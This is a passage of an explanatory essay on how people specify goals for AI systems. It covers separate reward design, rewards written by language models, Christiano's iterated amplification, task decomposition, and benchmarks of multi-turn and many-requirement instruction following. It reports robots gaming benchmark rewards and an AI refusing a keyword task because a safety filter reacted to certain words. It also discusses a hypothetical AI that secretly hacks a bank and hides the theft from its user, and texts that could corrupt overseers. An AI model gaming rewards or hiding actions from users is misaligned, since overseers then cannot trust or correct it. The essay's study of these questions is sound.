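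In the grid-world study, participants always did the separate condition first. Ratner and colleagues thought this might have slightly disadvantaged separate design, because participants had more practice by the joint condition. But participants may also have been tired by then, or found the joint version more irritating after an easier one. Their ease-of-use ratings rose from 2.35 for joint design to 5.49 for separate design, a 134% increase that was far above the average for the two studies. In the robot-arm study, the researchers varied the order, and separate design still took less time, led to lower regret and was rated easier to use.

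### Easy environments convey less

Three further grid-world experiments varied the environments to find out when separate design helps. On average, it reduced time by 25.7% and regret by 43.6%. The reduction in time was roughly half as large as in the main studies, and the reduction in regret roughly two thirds as large. Ratner and colleagues wrote in one version of their abstract that separate design "outperforms" joint design, and in the conference version that it "compares favorably", a softer claim that fits these results better.

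One experiment varied how many of the five terrain types each environment contained. Separate design had the clearest advantage with three or four terrains, and did about as well as joint design with two or five. With two terrains, people have only one trade-off to work out, which they can manage under either method. With all five, they have to set every weight for every environment, so dividing the work doesn't make it simpler. The pattern was strongest in the ease-of-use ratings. For time and regret, the differences at three and four terrains were not statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons.

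Another experiment varied the number of environments. Across three, five, seven and nine environments, separate design led to lower regret and better ratings, but it saved a significant amount of time only with five. With many environments, designing a reward for each one takes a long time.

The most informative experiment measured how difficult an environment is by its feasible reward set, which contains all the rewards that produce the desired path there. For a desired path *ξ* in environment *M*, the set is

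*F*(*M*, *ξ*) = {*θ* : *d*(*ξ*, *ξ*_*θ*) ≤ *ε*},

where *ξ*_*θ* is the best path under *θ*, *d* measures the distance between two paths, and *ε* is the difference that the designer will tolerate. In the grid worlds *ε* was zero, so the path had to match exactly. If an environment has a large feasible set, many different rewards will do, and a designer should soon find one. A joint design has to fall within the intersection of all the feasible sets, which may be very small even if each set is large.

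Designing a reward for each environment separately can save effort without losing evidence. Suppose a designer guesses rewards at random, and a quarter of all rewards work in each of five environments, independently of the others. Finding a reward for one environment takes four guesses on average, so finding one for each of the five takes about twenty. Finding a single reward that works in all five takes about 4⁵, or 1,024. Either way, the designer has narrowed the possibilities to 1/1,024 of what they were. Real designers watch what the robot does and adjust, so these numbers exaggerate the benefit.

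If nine rewards out of ten work in each environment instead, the designer needs just over one guess per environment. But five successes leave about 59% of the possible rewards as candidates, and some of those will fail in other environments. Joint design would also be easy, taking fewer than two guesses for all five environments together.

Eighty participants worked on sets of environments with large or small feasible sets and large or small intersections. As the researchers expected, people working separately on each environment spent less time on those with larger feasible sets, but the resulting rewards had higher regret in new environments. Regret was highest when both the feasible sets and their intersection were large, and lowest when both were small. Separate design reduced regret significantly when the feasible sets were large, but the reduction was not significant when they were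 small.

Simplifying a task until almost any specification will produce the right behaviour therefore makes mistakes in the specification harder to notice. In the example, shortening the road in environment A from six cells to two would make the task easier, because grass would only have to cost more than half as much as road. A designer could then give grass a lower cost than road and never notice. Lengthening the road to seven cells would make the task harder, because the correct costs would be 7 for the road route and 8 for the grass route. However, the faulty costs of 1, 1.6 and 3.3 would now send the robot across the grass and reveal the mistake.

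### Choosing informative environments

Later researchers have extended the method but do not seem to have repeated the user studies. In *Assisted Robust Reward Design*, He and Dragan (2021) had a program choose which environment a designer should consider next. The program kept a posterior over the true reward and proposed the environment that should most reduce uncertainty about that reward. In tests with simulated designers on a lane-merging task, this produced better rewards than choosing environments at random or choosing the most crowded roads, for both separate and joint design. One useful environment was a road with only two other cars, where the current reward made the robot car crash. An environment that looks simple can therefore be informative if plausible rewards lead to different behaviour in it.

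He and Dragan also tested the program with 14 robotics experts from their own university, who designed rewards for the driving behaviour they preferred. Nobody showed them a correct path, which removes one limitation of the earlier experiments. The environments the program chose led to the fewest violations, such as collisions and driving off the road, across seven checks. But the study only compared ways of choosing environments and did not test whether separate design beat joint design.

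No amount of feedback in one environment can supply information that the environment lacks. In the example, feedback in environment A can't establish the penalty for water, because A contains none. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves that combining two sources of data reduces uncertainty about the reward when each rules out possibilities that the other leaves open, and therefore suggests collecting data from several environments. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward ambiguous. They also wrote an algorithm that selects environments and then the feedback to give in each. With an average of about four to twelve environments, depending on the world and the kind of feedback, it brought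 regret in unseen environments to zero or nearly zero. Spreading feedback evenly over the available environments left more regret for the same number of queries. Their teacher was a program that already knew the true reward, so the result shows how much can be learned from the environments but doesn't test how well people can use them.

With more environments, the evidence also has more chances to conflict. Multiplying probabilities, as Ratner and colleagues do, works well if the observation model is roughly right. In *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021) studied cases where that model is wrong and two sources support different rewards. They argued that the robot should then become less certain and consider a wider range of rewards, and they designed an algorithm that does this. The algorithm balances caution against usefulness, because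 a robot that considers too many rewards possible has little basis for choosing what to do.

### Rewards written by language models

A designer can now describe a task in words and have a language model write the reward function as code. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) tested whether a sufficiently detailed description produces a good reward, as it should if understanding ordinary language were enough. They used Google's Gemini 3 on simulated insulin treatment, pandemic restrictions and motorway traffic. They scored how closely the written reward's ranking of 500 possible courses of events matched the true reward's ranking, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and about 0 meaning none.

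On an insulin task that prioritized the patient's health, the model scored 0.16 when it knew only the task and the available measurements. Adding a description of the objectives like one a careful person might write gave 0.27, and adding a far more detailed one based on the true reward's code gave 0.21. With only three runs of each, these differences are within the noise. The researchers then showed a model pairs of imagined outcomes that differed in at most two features, had it use the same descriptions to choose one outcome from each pair, and calculated the weights from its choices. The scores rose to 0.85 and 0.84, respectively. Each pair resembles an environment with few types of terrain, because the model has to judge only one or two trade-offs at a time. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected that this made the choices easier, but their method also has two language models discuss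 which features to use, which may explain part of the improvement.

Small comparisons did not always help. In the traffic simulation, when the only aim was to maximise average speed, the model wrote almost perfect rewards directly from both the ordinary and the detailed descriptions, scoring 0.94 and 1.00. When the aim was to balance speed against safe distances between vehicles, it scored 0.27 and 0.17. The comparison method did worse than this with the ordinary description and hardly better with the detailed one. In this simulation at least, the model could turn a single aim into a reward but could not do so for a trade-off, even one described in detail.

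*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) also breaks the job into smaller questions, but for non-experts. A person identifies the basic objectives, chooses measurable features that represent them, and compares outcomes to set the weights. Each answer rules out some possible weights, much as each environment does in separate reward design.

Developers of language models have also moved towards specifying goals case by case. A rubric is a list of criteria for grading an answer. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a shift from fixed rubrics to ones written for each question, often by another model. Developers can use the resulting grades as rewards in training. *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer* (2026) describes a project that grouped the criteria for individual questions in HealthBench, a medical benchmark, into 29 shared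 criteria and used those as a reward. The project's aim of deriving a general standard from judgements about particular cases resembles that of Ratner and colleagues, but it grouped written criteria instead of inferring a hidden reward.

Writing and testing many rewards quickly does not solve the problem of details missing from the description. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six methods in which a language model writes a reward, trains a simulated robot with it and revises the reward based on the results. In one run, a model wrote eight rewards from the same description of a robot pressing a button. The robot trained with the best reward succeeded 89% of the time, while the robot trained with the worst never succeeded.

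The researchers also checked whether robots with high scores behaved as a person would expect. Two of them rated videos of the robots, including 67 simulated humanoids. Nine humanoids earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward for walking or crawling, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The benchmark's reward was part of the problem, because the researchers could earn similar scores with simple scripts that made the robot hop while facing backwards or rock in place. In another simulation, a robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the patient's arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, about the weight of 300 kilograms.

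"Walk" and "scratch the itch" are short, bounded goals, but a person who sets them also expects the robot to achieve them in a certain way. That expectation is hard to add to the reward because people may not agree on it. The two raters' scores had a correlation of 0.83 for whether a robot had completed its task, but only 0.54 for whether it had done so naturally.

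## Splitting work so that each worker sees only a little

People in the reward-design study did better when they specified a robot's goal one environment at a time, and the robot then combined everything they had written. Developers can also divide a task among agents so that each sees only its own piece. A small piece gives an agent little to misread, but it may leave out a fact the agent needs to understand what the person wanted.

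Paul Christiano faced this trade-off in iterated amplification, his plan for training very capable AI systems that keep trying to help their operators. An overseer, at first a person, answers questions and splits hard ones into easier ones. The overseer hands these to assistants that act as copies of the overseer, then combines their answers. The copies may split their own questions further. Christiano calls this step amplification because the team can do more than any of its members. Developers then train a new assistant to do alone much of what the team did, and copies of that assistant form the next team.

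*Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a summary that Christiano endorsed, compares each round to two steps forward and one step back. The new assistant is stronger than the old one but much weaker than the whole team, so the team can audit its work.

### How much each worker may see

The plan has two versions. In one, the high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to read as much of the input as they can, delegate parts of the work and look at the results. The input can be any request in ordinary language. In the other, the low-bandwidth overseer accepts only inputs from a fixed, finite set. This restriction applies to both the original question and the answers from other copies, though the overseer can pass along longer material without reading it.

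Christiano guessed that a set of about 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that a set of 10³⁰ probably would not. Identifying one of *N* inputs takes log₂ *N* bits, so these sets correspond to about 27 and 100 bits. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 10⁸ inputs are just enough to cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ are more than enough to cover every seven-word phrase.

The reason for such a severe limit is security. Somewhere among all possible texts there may be one that would turn an overseer against the operator, such as a misleading philosophical argument or a piece of blackmail. A corrupted copy could then pass the text to others. Large teams make this more likely. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of encountering such a text, the chance that at least one copy in a team of a million does so is

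1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Developers can examine a small set of inputs in advance. If each person handled one input per second, a thousand people working around the clock could record the overseer's response to all 10⁸ inputs in a little over a day. At the same rate, a billion people would need more than two thousand times the age of the universe to cover 10³⁰ inputs.

A complete record of this kind is a lookup table that could replace the overseer. Anyone who expects low-bandwidth oversight to handle a task must therefore expect that a large network of lookup tables could handle it. That is not absurd, since computers are made of logic gates that each do little more than look up one output for a pair of inputs. But an engineer who understands the whole computation has to decide how to connect the gates.

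### Translating a sentence in pieces

Suppose a user wants an English translation of the German sentence *Sie gab ihm einen Korb*. In the high-bandwidth version, a bilingual overseer reads the sentence, recognises an idiom and writes "She turned him down."

In the low-bandwidth version, no worker may read more than two words at a time. The worker in charge receives the instruction to translate and a label that stands for the sentence, and sends parts of the sentence to three colleagues. One translates *Sie gab* as "She gave", another *ihm* as "him", and the third *einen Korb* as "a basket". The worker in charge has the parts joined in order, and the user receives "She gave him a basket." The translation is wrong, even though nobody made a mistake with their own part.

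The team would do better if it were told to check each verb together with its object. A worker who knew German and saw only *gab* and *Korb* would report that the pair is often an idiom. But the woman may really have handed over a basket, so the team would need to ask more small questions, such as whether the previous sentence mentions food or whether the man has just proposed. Somebody has to think of these questions in advance. A translator who reads the whole page can use knowledge of the language that they could never write down as a list of checks.

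Christiano accepted that the workers would lose some abilities, including part of their skill at translation. He proposed splitting tasks anyway and having the system learn to use outside help, such as human translators, safely. He also thought that some tasks that seem to require a view of the whole could be done in small pieces. In a game he tried, two debaters argue about what a picture shows, and the judge cannot see it. One might claim that it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and then that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, he believed that an honest debater could win quite easily.

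The high-bandwidth version also depends on splitting the work. People who have never studied a subject may not be able to solve a problem from its textbook if each of them has only 15 minutes with the book. Ought, a research organisation, planned experiments on this question under the name "factored cognition". If people can't solve such problems in 15-minute pieces, that would count against both versions, since two-word pieces would not make the problems easier.

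### Whether understanding survives the split

Wei Dai, who debated the plan with Christiano, doubted that a team of such limited workers could understand requests. Sentences are often ambiguous, and someone with a shallow knowledge of the language may not notice. Dai expected the low-bandwidth overseer to interpret requests too literally without realising it, and so never to ask the user for clarification.

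Dai had the same worry about corrigibility, meaning here being helpful to the user while keeping the user in control. When people try to help someone, they form a picture of that person, use it to interpret the request, and weigh the request against what the person would object to. They can't fully explain how they do this. If the skill works only on whole requests, workers who see fragments can't use it. Dai considered whether the team could learn it from outsiders, but thought the same dilemma would return, because large pieces of text might corrupt the people who read them and small pieces would not contain enough information.

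Christiano replied that misreading a request does not make a system incorrigible, just as he had argued that it does not make one misaligned. In Dai's example, someone asks an AI to make money, and it secretly hacks into a bank without knowing that the user would object. Christiano expected a competent system to avoid such an obvious error. He was more concerned about an AI that hid the theft because it knew the user would stop it. He hoped that a system without that motive would remain open to correction while its understanding improved. Openness to correction protects the user only if somebody notices the misunderstanding in time, and it may be too late if the AI has already deleted the only copy of a colleague's work.

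Splitting a question can also produce a bad plan from reasonable parts. One way to divide "What should I do for this user?" is to ask one worker what the user values and a second worker which action is best according to those values. The second worker would treat the first worker's rough answer as exact and pursue it as far as possible. Christiano agreed that this division was bad. He would instead ask what to do given a best guess about the user's values, because the worker could then answer that it should learn more first.

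In the FAQ's example, an operator wants to increase YouTube's revenue. One group of agents proposes more views as a subgoal, and another group pursues views without knowing why anyone wants them. The second group has a simpler task, since it only has to raise one number, but it might count every view three times. It can't tell that this is useless because nobody told it about the revenue. The FAQ also acknowledges that after a hundred layers of delegation, the last agent could have a badly distorted version of what the operator wanted. It proposes training every agent to ask the layer above whenever it is unsure. This works only if agents can tell when they should be unsure, and Dai doubted that they could. Christiano agreed that corrigibility might not be safely learnable, and said that he would then be far more pessimistic about the whole plan.

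### A million moves without an error

Splitting has worked very well on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves. When researchers asked single language models to write out whole solutions, the models usually succeeded with up to five or six disks, but their success rate fell to zero as more disks were added.

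Errors compound over a long solution, just as they do over a long list of requirements. An agent that gets each move right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of getting 1,000 moves right in a row. The twenty-disk solution takes 1,048,575 moves, and the agent's chance of finishing it without an error is less than 1 in 10⁴⁵⁵.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) gave each move to a separate agent running on GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model. Each agent received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. It replied with its move and the new position, which went to the next agent. The system solved the twenty-disk puzzle perfectly.

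Each agent saw at most one earlier move. Twenty disks have 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, legal arrangements, because each disk can be on any peg and the rules determine the order on each peg. Even with the previous move included, the part of the prompt that changed carried only about 34 bits, much closer to Christiano's lower figure than to his upper one.

A million agents also have a million chances to make a mistake, so splitting alone would not have been enough. But it let Meyerson and colleagues check every move by voting. For each move, they collected answers until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a single answer is correct with probability *p*, and all the wrong answers agree with one another, the probability that the correct answer wins is

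1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999, a lead of two votes lowers the error rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. The chance of 1,000 correct moves then rises from 37% to 99.9%. The twenty-disk puzzle would still fail about two times in three, but a lead of three would raise its success rate to 99.9%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so small pieces need few extra votes even in a long task. Large pieces need many more answers because long answers rarely match exactly. According to the researchers' formulas, giving each agent 10,000 moves instead of one would raise the cost more than ten thousandfold at this error rate.

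The formula assumes that agents make their errors independently, which was not quite true. The researchers discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), because they suspected that these came from confused agents. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. In one long answer, the agent wrongly treated a disk that lay under another as movable. It therefore found three legal moves, although its instructions said there would be exactly one, and it kept going over the contradiction until it ran out of space for its answer. An agent with a user to consult could have asked about the contradiction, but this system discarded the answer and tried again.

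Most moves needed only three votes, but one needed eighteen. The prompt gave each peg as a list of disks with the top disk last. On that move, some agents read one list from the wrong end and tried to put disk 13 on disk 14, which lay under ten smaller disks. They disagreed about where to write disk 13 in the list, so their votes split and the correct answer won.

Voting can't correct a misreading that most of the workers share. If two in five workers recognised the idiom about the basket and the rest agreed on the literal version, the correct translation would win 23% of the time when a three-vote lead was required. It would win even less often if the required lead were larger.

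The puzzle also suits this method unusually well. The current position of the disks contains everything an agent needs to know about the moves so far. The prompt supplied a strategy that works for any even number of disks, so no agent had to plan. Meyerson and colleagues supplied it because they wanted to test whether agents could carry out a plan, not devise one. The experiment is strong evidence that small contexts prevent errors of execution. But because the goal was completely explicit, it provides almost no evidence about whether agents can work out what a person left unsaid.

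### One request in several messages

A user can also split a request over several messages, so that the agent eventually receives all the information but only a little at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) divided each of 600 complete instructions from existing benchmarks into small parts, called shards. In one instruction, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the question is how long he will need to have 60. In the divided version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, then gives the rate, the target and the melting in later messages.

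The researchers compared three conditions, in which models received the original instruction, all the shards as a list in one message, or at most one shard per message from a simulated user. In the third condition, nobody told the models that more details would follow. The list controlled for any information lost in the rewording. The six kinds of task included writing code, querying databases and summarising documents. The researchers tested 15 models and ran each instruction ten times in every condition, producing more than 200,000 conversations in total.

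When models received the shards together in a list, they averaged 95% of their score on the original instructions. When the shards came one at a time, they averaged 61%, a loss of 39%. Laban and colleagues also describe the loss as a fall from 90% to 65%, which would be 28%, but their detailed results support the larger figure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models at the time, fell from 97% to 44% on database queries. On tasks with a single correct answer, the conversation ended as soon as the model got it right, so models that received the shards one at a time did worse despite having several attempts.

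The models could still do the tasks, but their scores varied much more between runs. For each instruction, the researchers measured aptitude as the 90th-percentile score over the ten runs, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. With shards, aptitude fell by 16% while unreliability more than doubled. A model's good and bad runs on the same instruction typically differed by about 50 points.

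Laban and colleagues attribute much of this to premature answers. A model given only the rate of 20 snowballs an hour and the target of 60 may answer that Jay needs three hours. When it is then told about the melting, it should start again and arrive at five hours, but models tended to build on their earlier answers. On the code and maths tasks, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange scored 31 on average, compared with 64 when it waited until the last fifth. This does not prove that waiting helped, because the researchers did not control when models answered. Models also gave too much weight to the first and last messages and wrote long replies full of their own assumptions. The two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, did no better than the others.

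GPT-4o's average score on four tasks was 91 with the list and 59 with the separate messages. When the user restated every shard in a final message, the score rose only to 77. That message contained the same information as the list, so the remaining 14-point gap must come from the earlier messages, including the model's own wrong answers. The researchers therefore advise users to gather their requirements into one message and start a new conversation.

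In a further test, the researchers divided 31 instructions into two to eight parts. The models became unreliable with only two parts, and adding more did not make them much worse. Translation was an exception. When the user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, two models translated it about as well as when they saw all ten sentences at once. The scoring method may have missed errors that involve several sentences, but most sentences, unlike the parts of an idiom, can be translated without what follows.

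The simulated users were more orderly than real ones, since they always supplied everything the model needed by the end, so Laban and colleagues think their results probably understate the problem in ordinary use. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the loss may be larger or smaller in current ones.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*. They argue that the models are capable enough, and blame a gap between what users intend and what models take them to mean. They report a method that significantly reduces the loss across a range of models. The small fall in aptitude fits their view. But the snowball example suggests that the two explanations are compatible. A model that answers too early has misjudged whether the user has finished, and then does badly because of what it has already written.

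### Requirements that must last fifty turns

A user may state a requirement once and expect the model to follow it for the rest of the conversation. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this, using 1,400 simulated conversations of 50 turns each. They collected requirements such as "don't use any pronouns" from real conversations and removed those that were subjective or that models would meet without being told. In each turn, a simulated user asked a new everyday question, and another model judged whether the answer met every requirement that still applied.

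When the user stated one requirement at the start, the average accuracy of the eleven models fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. When the user stated three at the start, it fell by 38%. When the user started with one and added two more later, it fell by 63%. Part of the 63% decline comes from having three requirements instead of one. But once the third requirement was in force, accuracy was also lower than in conversations that had begun with all three, even though the user had stated some of the requirements more recently.

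Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the eleven, showed the same pattern with smaller losses. Its accuracy fell by no more than 12% with a single requirement, by 25% with three given together and by 40% with three added over time.

These failures probably have little to do with misunderstanding, since "don't use any pronouns" means the same on turn 50 as on turn 1. When the user replaced a requirement with a new one, accuracy returned to about its initial level, so models could still follow a new instruction late in a long conversation. Accuracy then declined again, often faster than before.

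Some of the decline may have occurred because the researchers dropped the oldest messages, which could include the requirement itself, when a conversation became too long for a model. They ruled this out for one set of conversations, in which the user added and replaced requirements at random and had stated every active requirement within the previous 15 turns. Average accuracy still fell by 27% in that set. The judging model also wrongly rejected about 12% of good answers in a separate check, but a constant error rate would lower all the scores without producing a decline.

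### What each piece has to contain

A piece is large enough if the worker would give the same answer after seeing everything else. Let *h* be the whole request and its history, and let *s* be the part that a worker receives. Splitting loses nothing that matters if there is some rule *f* for which

correct answer(*h*) = *f*(*s*)

in every case. The Towers of Hanoi meets this condition exactly, because two histories that lead to the same position and the same last move require the same next move. A document split into sentences comes close to meeting it. The sentence about the basket fails when workers see two words at a time, because the same two words require different translations in different stories.

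The condition also explains why performance fell on the snowball problem but not on translation. Each new sentence adds to the translation without changing the earlier part, whereas the fact about melting changes the entire answer. Laban and colleagues expect the largest losses on tasks like the snowball problem, where a model must produce something that meets several requirements and each new detail can change the whole result.

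Deleting old branches has elements of both. A separate agent could check each branch to see whether its work is already in the main version, and the other branches wouldn't affect its answer. But if the agent must also decide whether to delete the branch, it needs the release calendar and some idea of what the programmer meant by "old". Including these in every prompt makes the prompts longer, but each agent still doesn't have to read the history of the other thirteen branches.

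Giving each worker less to read helps only if whoever divides the work understands the request well enough to know what to include. In the Hanoi experiment, the researchers divided the work themselves. Meyerson and colleagues also made a first attempt at having agents divide it, using multiplication problems. Some agents proposed ways to split a problem, and others voted on the proposals. With enough votes, the system solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. Every correct way of splitting a multiplication gives the same product, but agents that split "clean up the old branches" in different ways might delete different branches. A vote would select the most common reading of the request, which may not be what the programmer meant.

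## Adding requirements to a single request

A user who doesn't split up a task can still make the request more precise by adding requirements. "Clean up the old branches, but keep the release branches, leave anything changed this month, and show me the list first" leaves an agent less to guess than "Clean up the old branches" alone, but it also gives the agent more instructions to follow. To measure how much the extra requirements lower an agent's score, an experimenter has to add them to the same task. Some earlier tests used different tasks for different numbers of requirements, so a lower score could mean only that the tasks were harder.

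### One to ten requirements

For their ManyIFEval benchmark, Harada and colleagues took 216 writing tasks and wrote ten versions of each, with one to ten requirements. They used 15 types of requirement that a program can check, such as keywords, word counts and a ban on commas, and combined only requirements that a single answer could meet together. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) uses a similar design, adding ten instructions to each of 538 queries.

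One of the 216 tasks is to write a blog post about getting a good night's sleep. One version has five requirements: exactly two bullet points, at least six uses of the letter *m*, at least two placeholders in square brackets, at least 400 words, and no use of the words "reason" or "review". OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o wrote a sensible post, but with at least four bullet points instead of two.

There are two ways to score such answers. Suppose a model answers *m* prompts with *n* requirements each, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if answer *i* meets requirement *j* and 0 if it does not. Then

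accuracy per requirement = (1/*mn*) Σᵢ Σⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ,

accuracy per prompt = (1/*m*) Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × … × *s*ᵢₙ).

A model that misses one of ten requirements in every answer scores 90% per requirement and 0% per prompt. The score per prompt is usually closer to what users care about. Ai2, the research institute that created a similar benchmark called IFBench, notes that people often ask for several things at once.

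When a program checked the answers, accuracy per prompt was 0.574 with five requirements and 0.213 with ten. Harada and colleagues report these figures in a comparison of scoring methods that does not name the model being scored, but they match GPT-4o's results elsewhere in the paper. If the model met each requirement independently, its accuracy per requirement would be

0.574^(1/5) ≈ 0.89 and 0.213^(1/10) ≈ 0.86.

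The measured rates were 0.89 and 0.85, compared with 0.94 for a single requirement. If the rate had stayed at 0.94, GPT-4o would have met all ten requirements in about 54% of its answers. Having ten requirements instead of one therefore explains the fall from 94% to 54%, and the further fall to 21% occurred because each requirement became harder to meet.

When a request has ten requirements, small differences in how often a model meets each one greatly affect how often it meets them all. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model, met 98% of the individual requirements in such requests, but met all ten in 78% of its answers. These differences can be missed in tests with one requirement. Qwen2.5-72B, an open model, did slightly better than GPT-4o with one requirement, but it met all ten in only 2% of its answers.

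### When a model checks the answers

Harada and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the answers. By its judgments, accuracy per prompt was 0.815 with five requirements and 0.657 with ten. Taking the fifth and tenth roots gives about 0.96 per requirement in both cases, so anyone relying on the judge would conclude that extra requirements did not make the others harder.

Even if the judge accepted every correct answer to the ten-requirement prompts, it must also have accepted incorrect answers that made up at least 44% of all answers. That is more than half of the incorrect answers, and the same calculation gives more than half for five requirements. The judge's scores became more misleading mainly because there were more incorrect answers for it to accept.

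Vasileva suggests that this is because a judge with many requirements to check faces much the same difficulty as the model that wrote the answer. She therefore used only programs to check answers in her own benchmark. But a program can't reliably check whether a text has the right tone or answers the user's real question. Program checks therefore give the most reliable scores for the requirements that leave the least room for misunderstanding.

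### Hundreds of keywords

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) raised the number of instructions to 500. In their benchmark, IFScale, a model must write a business report that includes between 10 and 500 exact words taken from company filings. They tested 20 models five times at each list length and measured the share of required words that appeared in the report. The best model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, included 68.9% of the 500 words.

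The models declined in three ways. Some were almost perfect up to a threshold and then fell quickly, others declined steadily, and the weakest lost most of their accuracy early and then levelled off. One model of each kind shows the difference:

| Model | 10 words | 50 words | 100 words | 250 words | 500 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3, high effort (threshold) | 100% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 97.8% | 62.8% |
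| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (steady) | 100% | 99.6% | 94.8% | 72.9% | 52.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout (early) | 100% | 54.4% | 27.2% | 9.3% | 6.7% |

These scores are per requirement, and they are much higher than scores per prompt would be. Gemini 2.5 Pro included 98.4% of the words when the prompt required 100. If it missed words independently, only about one report in five would have contained all 100.

The 2025 scores are out of date. *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, a post by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI agents, describes a repeat of the test in May 2026. Three of the original models produced curves like the earlier ones, but newer models included all 500 words. Arize had to build a vocabulary of 10,000 words to find their limits. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words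 at about 750 and left out nearly half at 2,000.

Several of the newer models also failed in new ways. Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes refused to answer, apparently because a safety filter reacted to combinations of words such as "anthrax" and "cyanide". With very long lists, Gemini 3.1 Pro could use its whole output on reasoning and produce little or no report. GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and explained that a coherent report could not practically include thousands of required terms. Arize counted this as a failure but conceded that the objection was reasonable. A model that objects in this way has understood the request, including the need for coherence, better than one that strings the words together.

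### Why seven rules can be harder than 500

Arize concluded that developers can now put very long lists of instructions in a single prompt. But Vasileva tested fifteen models with up to twelve varied rules, and even the best, again GPT-5.5, fell below 50% accuracy per prompt at seven rules. Twelve of the fifteen fell below 50% at three rules or fewer.

The two tests use very different requirements. A model can include a keyword anywhere in a report, and doing so rarely interferes with including another. A rule about the number of paragraphs applies to the whole text, and any later revision might break it. When given only one rule, Vasileva's models included required words 98% of the time and produced the right number of paragraphs almost every time. Across all her tests, the rates were 80% for required words and 40% for paragraph counts.

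When she raised the answer length limit for Claude 4.7 Opus from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, the model moved from tenth place to second. Some failures that look like an inability to handle many rules may therefore occur because a model reaches its length limit.

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tested five models on writing short essays under 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always the same and covered matters such as length, the first word and the closing sentence. The rest required or banned particular words. Claude Sonnet 5 met every rule in 94% of its essays with ten rules, 75% with twenty and 24% with forty. With eighty rules, none of its 160 essays met them all, and the other four models succeeded in only 0% to 2% of theirs. The format may partly explain this drop, since a short essay has little room for dozens of required words.

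In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) tried to make the number of rules a proper unit of measurement. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, a meaningless text and a list of rules for replacing one word with another. Each replacement was either right or wrong, and no rule affected another. From 642,430 replacements, he estimated that the model could handle 37 to 38 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. When the rules applied to every word in the text, the estimate was 18 to 19 rules.

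This measures one kind of load precisely, but it doesn't predict how many requirements of another kind a model can handle. In the keyword test, the same model included 94% of the words when given ten and 66% when given fifty. A user would therefore have to test requirements like their own to find out whether a request is too long.

Requirements from real agents are more varied still. *AGENTIF* (2025) takes its instructions from working agent applications, so they resemble what an agent receives far more closely than a list of keywords does. They average 1,723 words and about twelve constraints. Some constraints apply only under certain conditions, and others concern the format for calling a tool. According to Kutomanov's review of the field, the best model tested fully met fewer than 30% of these instructions, and models had most trouble with complicated conditions and tool descriptions.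 The models date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentage is probably out of date.

### Misunderstanding or losing track

All the requirements in the controlled experiments are explicit, and models can meet most of them one at a time. If a model writes three paragraphs when that is the only rule, but four when there are seven other rules, it probably still understands what "three paragraphs" means. It has either lost track of the rule or failed to satisfy it together with the others.

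Kutomanov's experiment supports this view, because the replacement rules leave almost nothing to interpret and performance still falls as the list grows. The keyword test also supports it. Jaroslawicz and colleagues distinguished omitting a word from using the wrong form of it, such as "accountable" for "accountability". A model that used the wrong form might have misread "exact word". But with 500 words, every model they tested omitted words several times as often as it altered them, and Llama 4 Scout omitted about 35 for each one it altered.

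Reasoning models provide more direct evidence because they write out how they approach a request. When DeepSeek-R1 received the prompt about sleep, it restated all five requirements correctly and generated words containing *m* before it began the post. Harada and colleagues suggest that reasoning helps models understand the requirements as well as follow them. In their writing test, DeepSeek-R1 met all ten requirements in 38% of its answers, twice the rate of DeepSeek-V3, which does not reason first. However, a model that restates a requirement correctly before breaking it has not misunderstood it in any simple sense.

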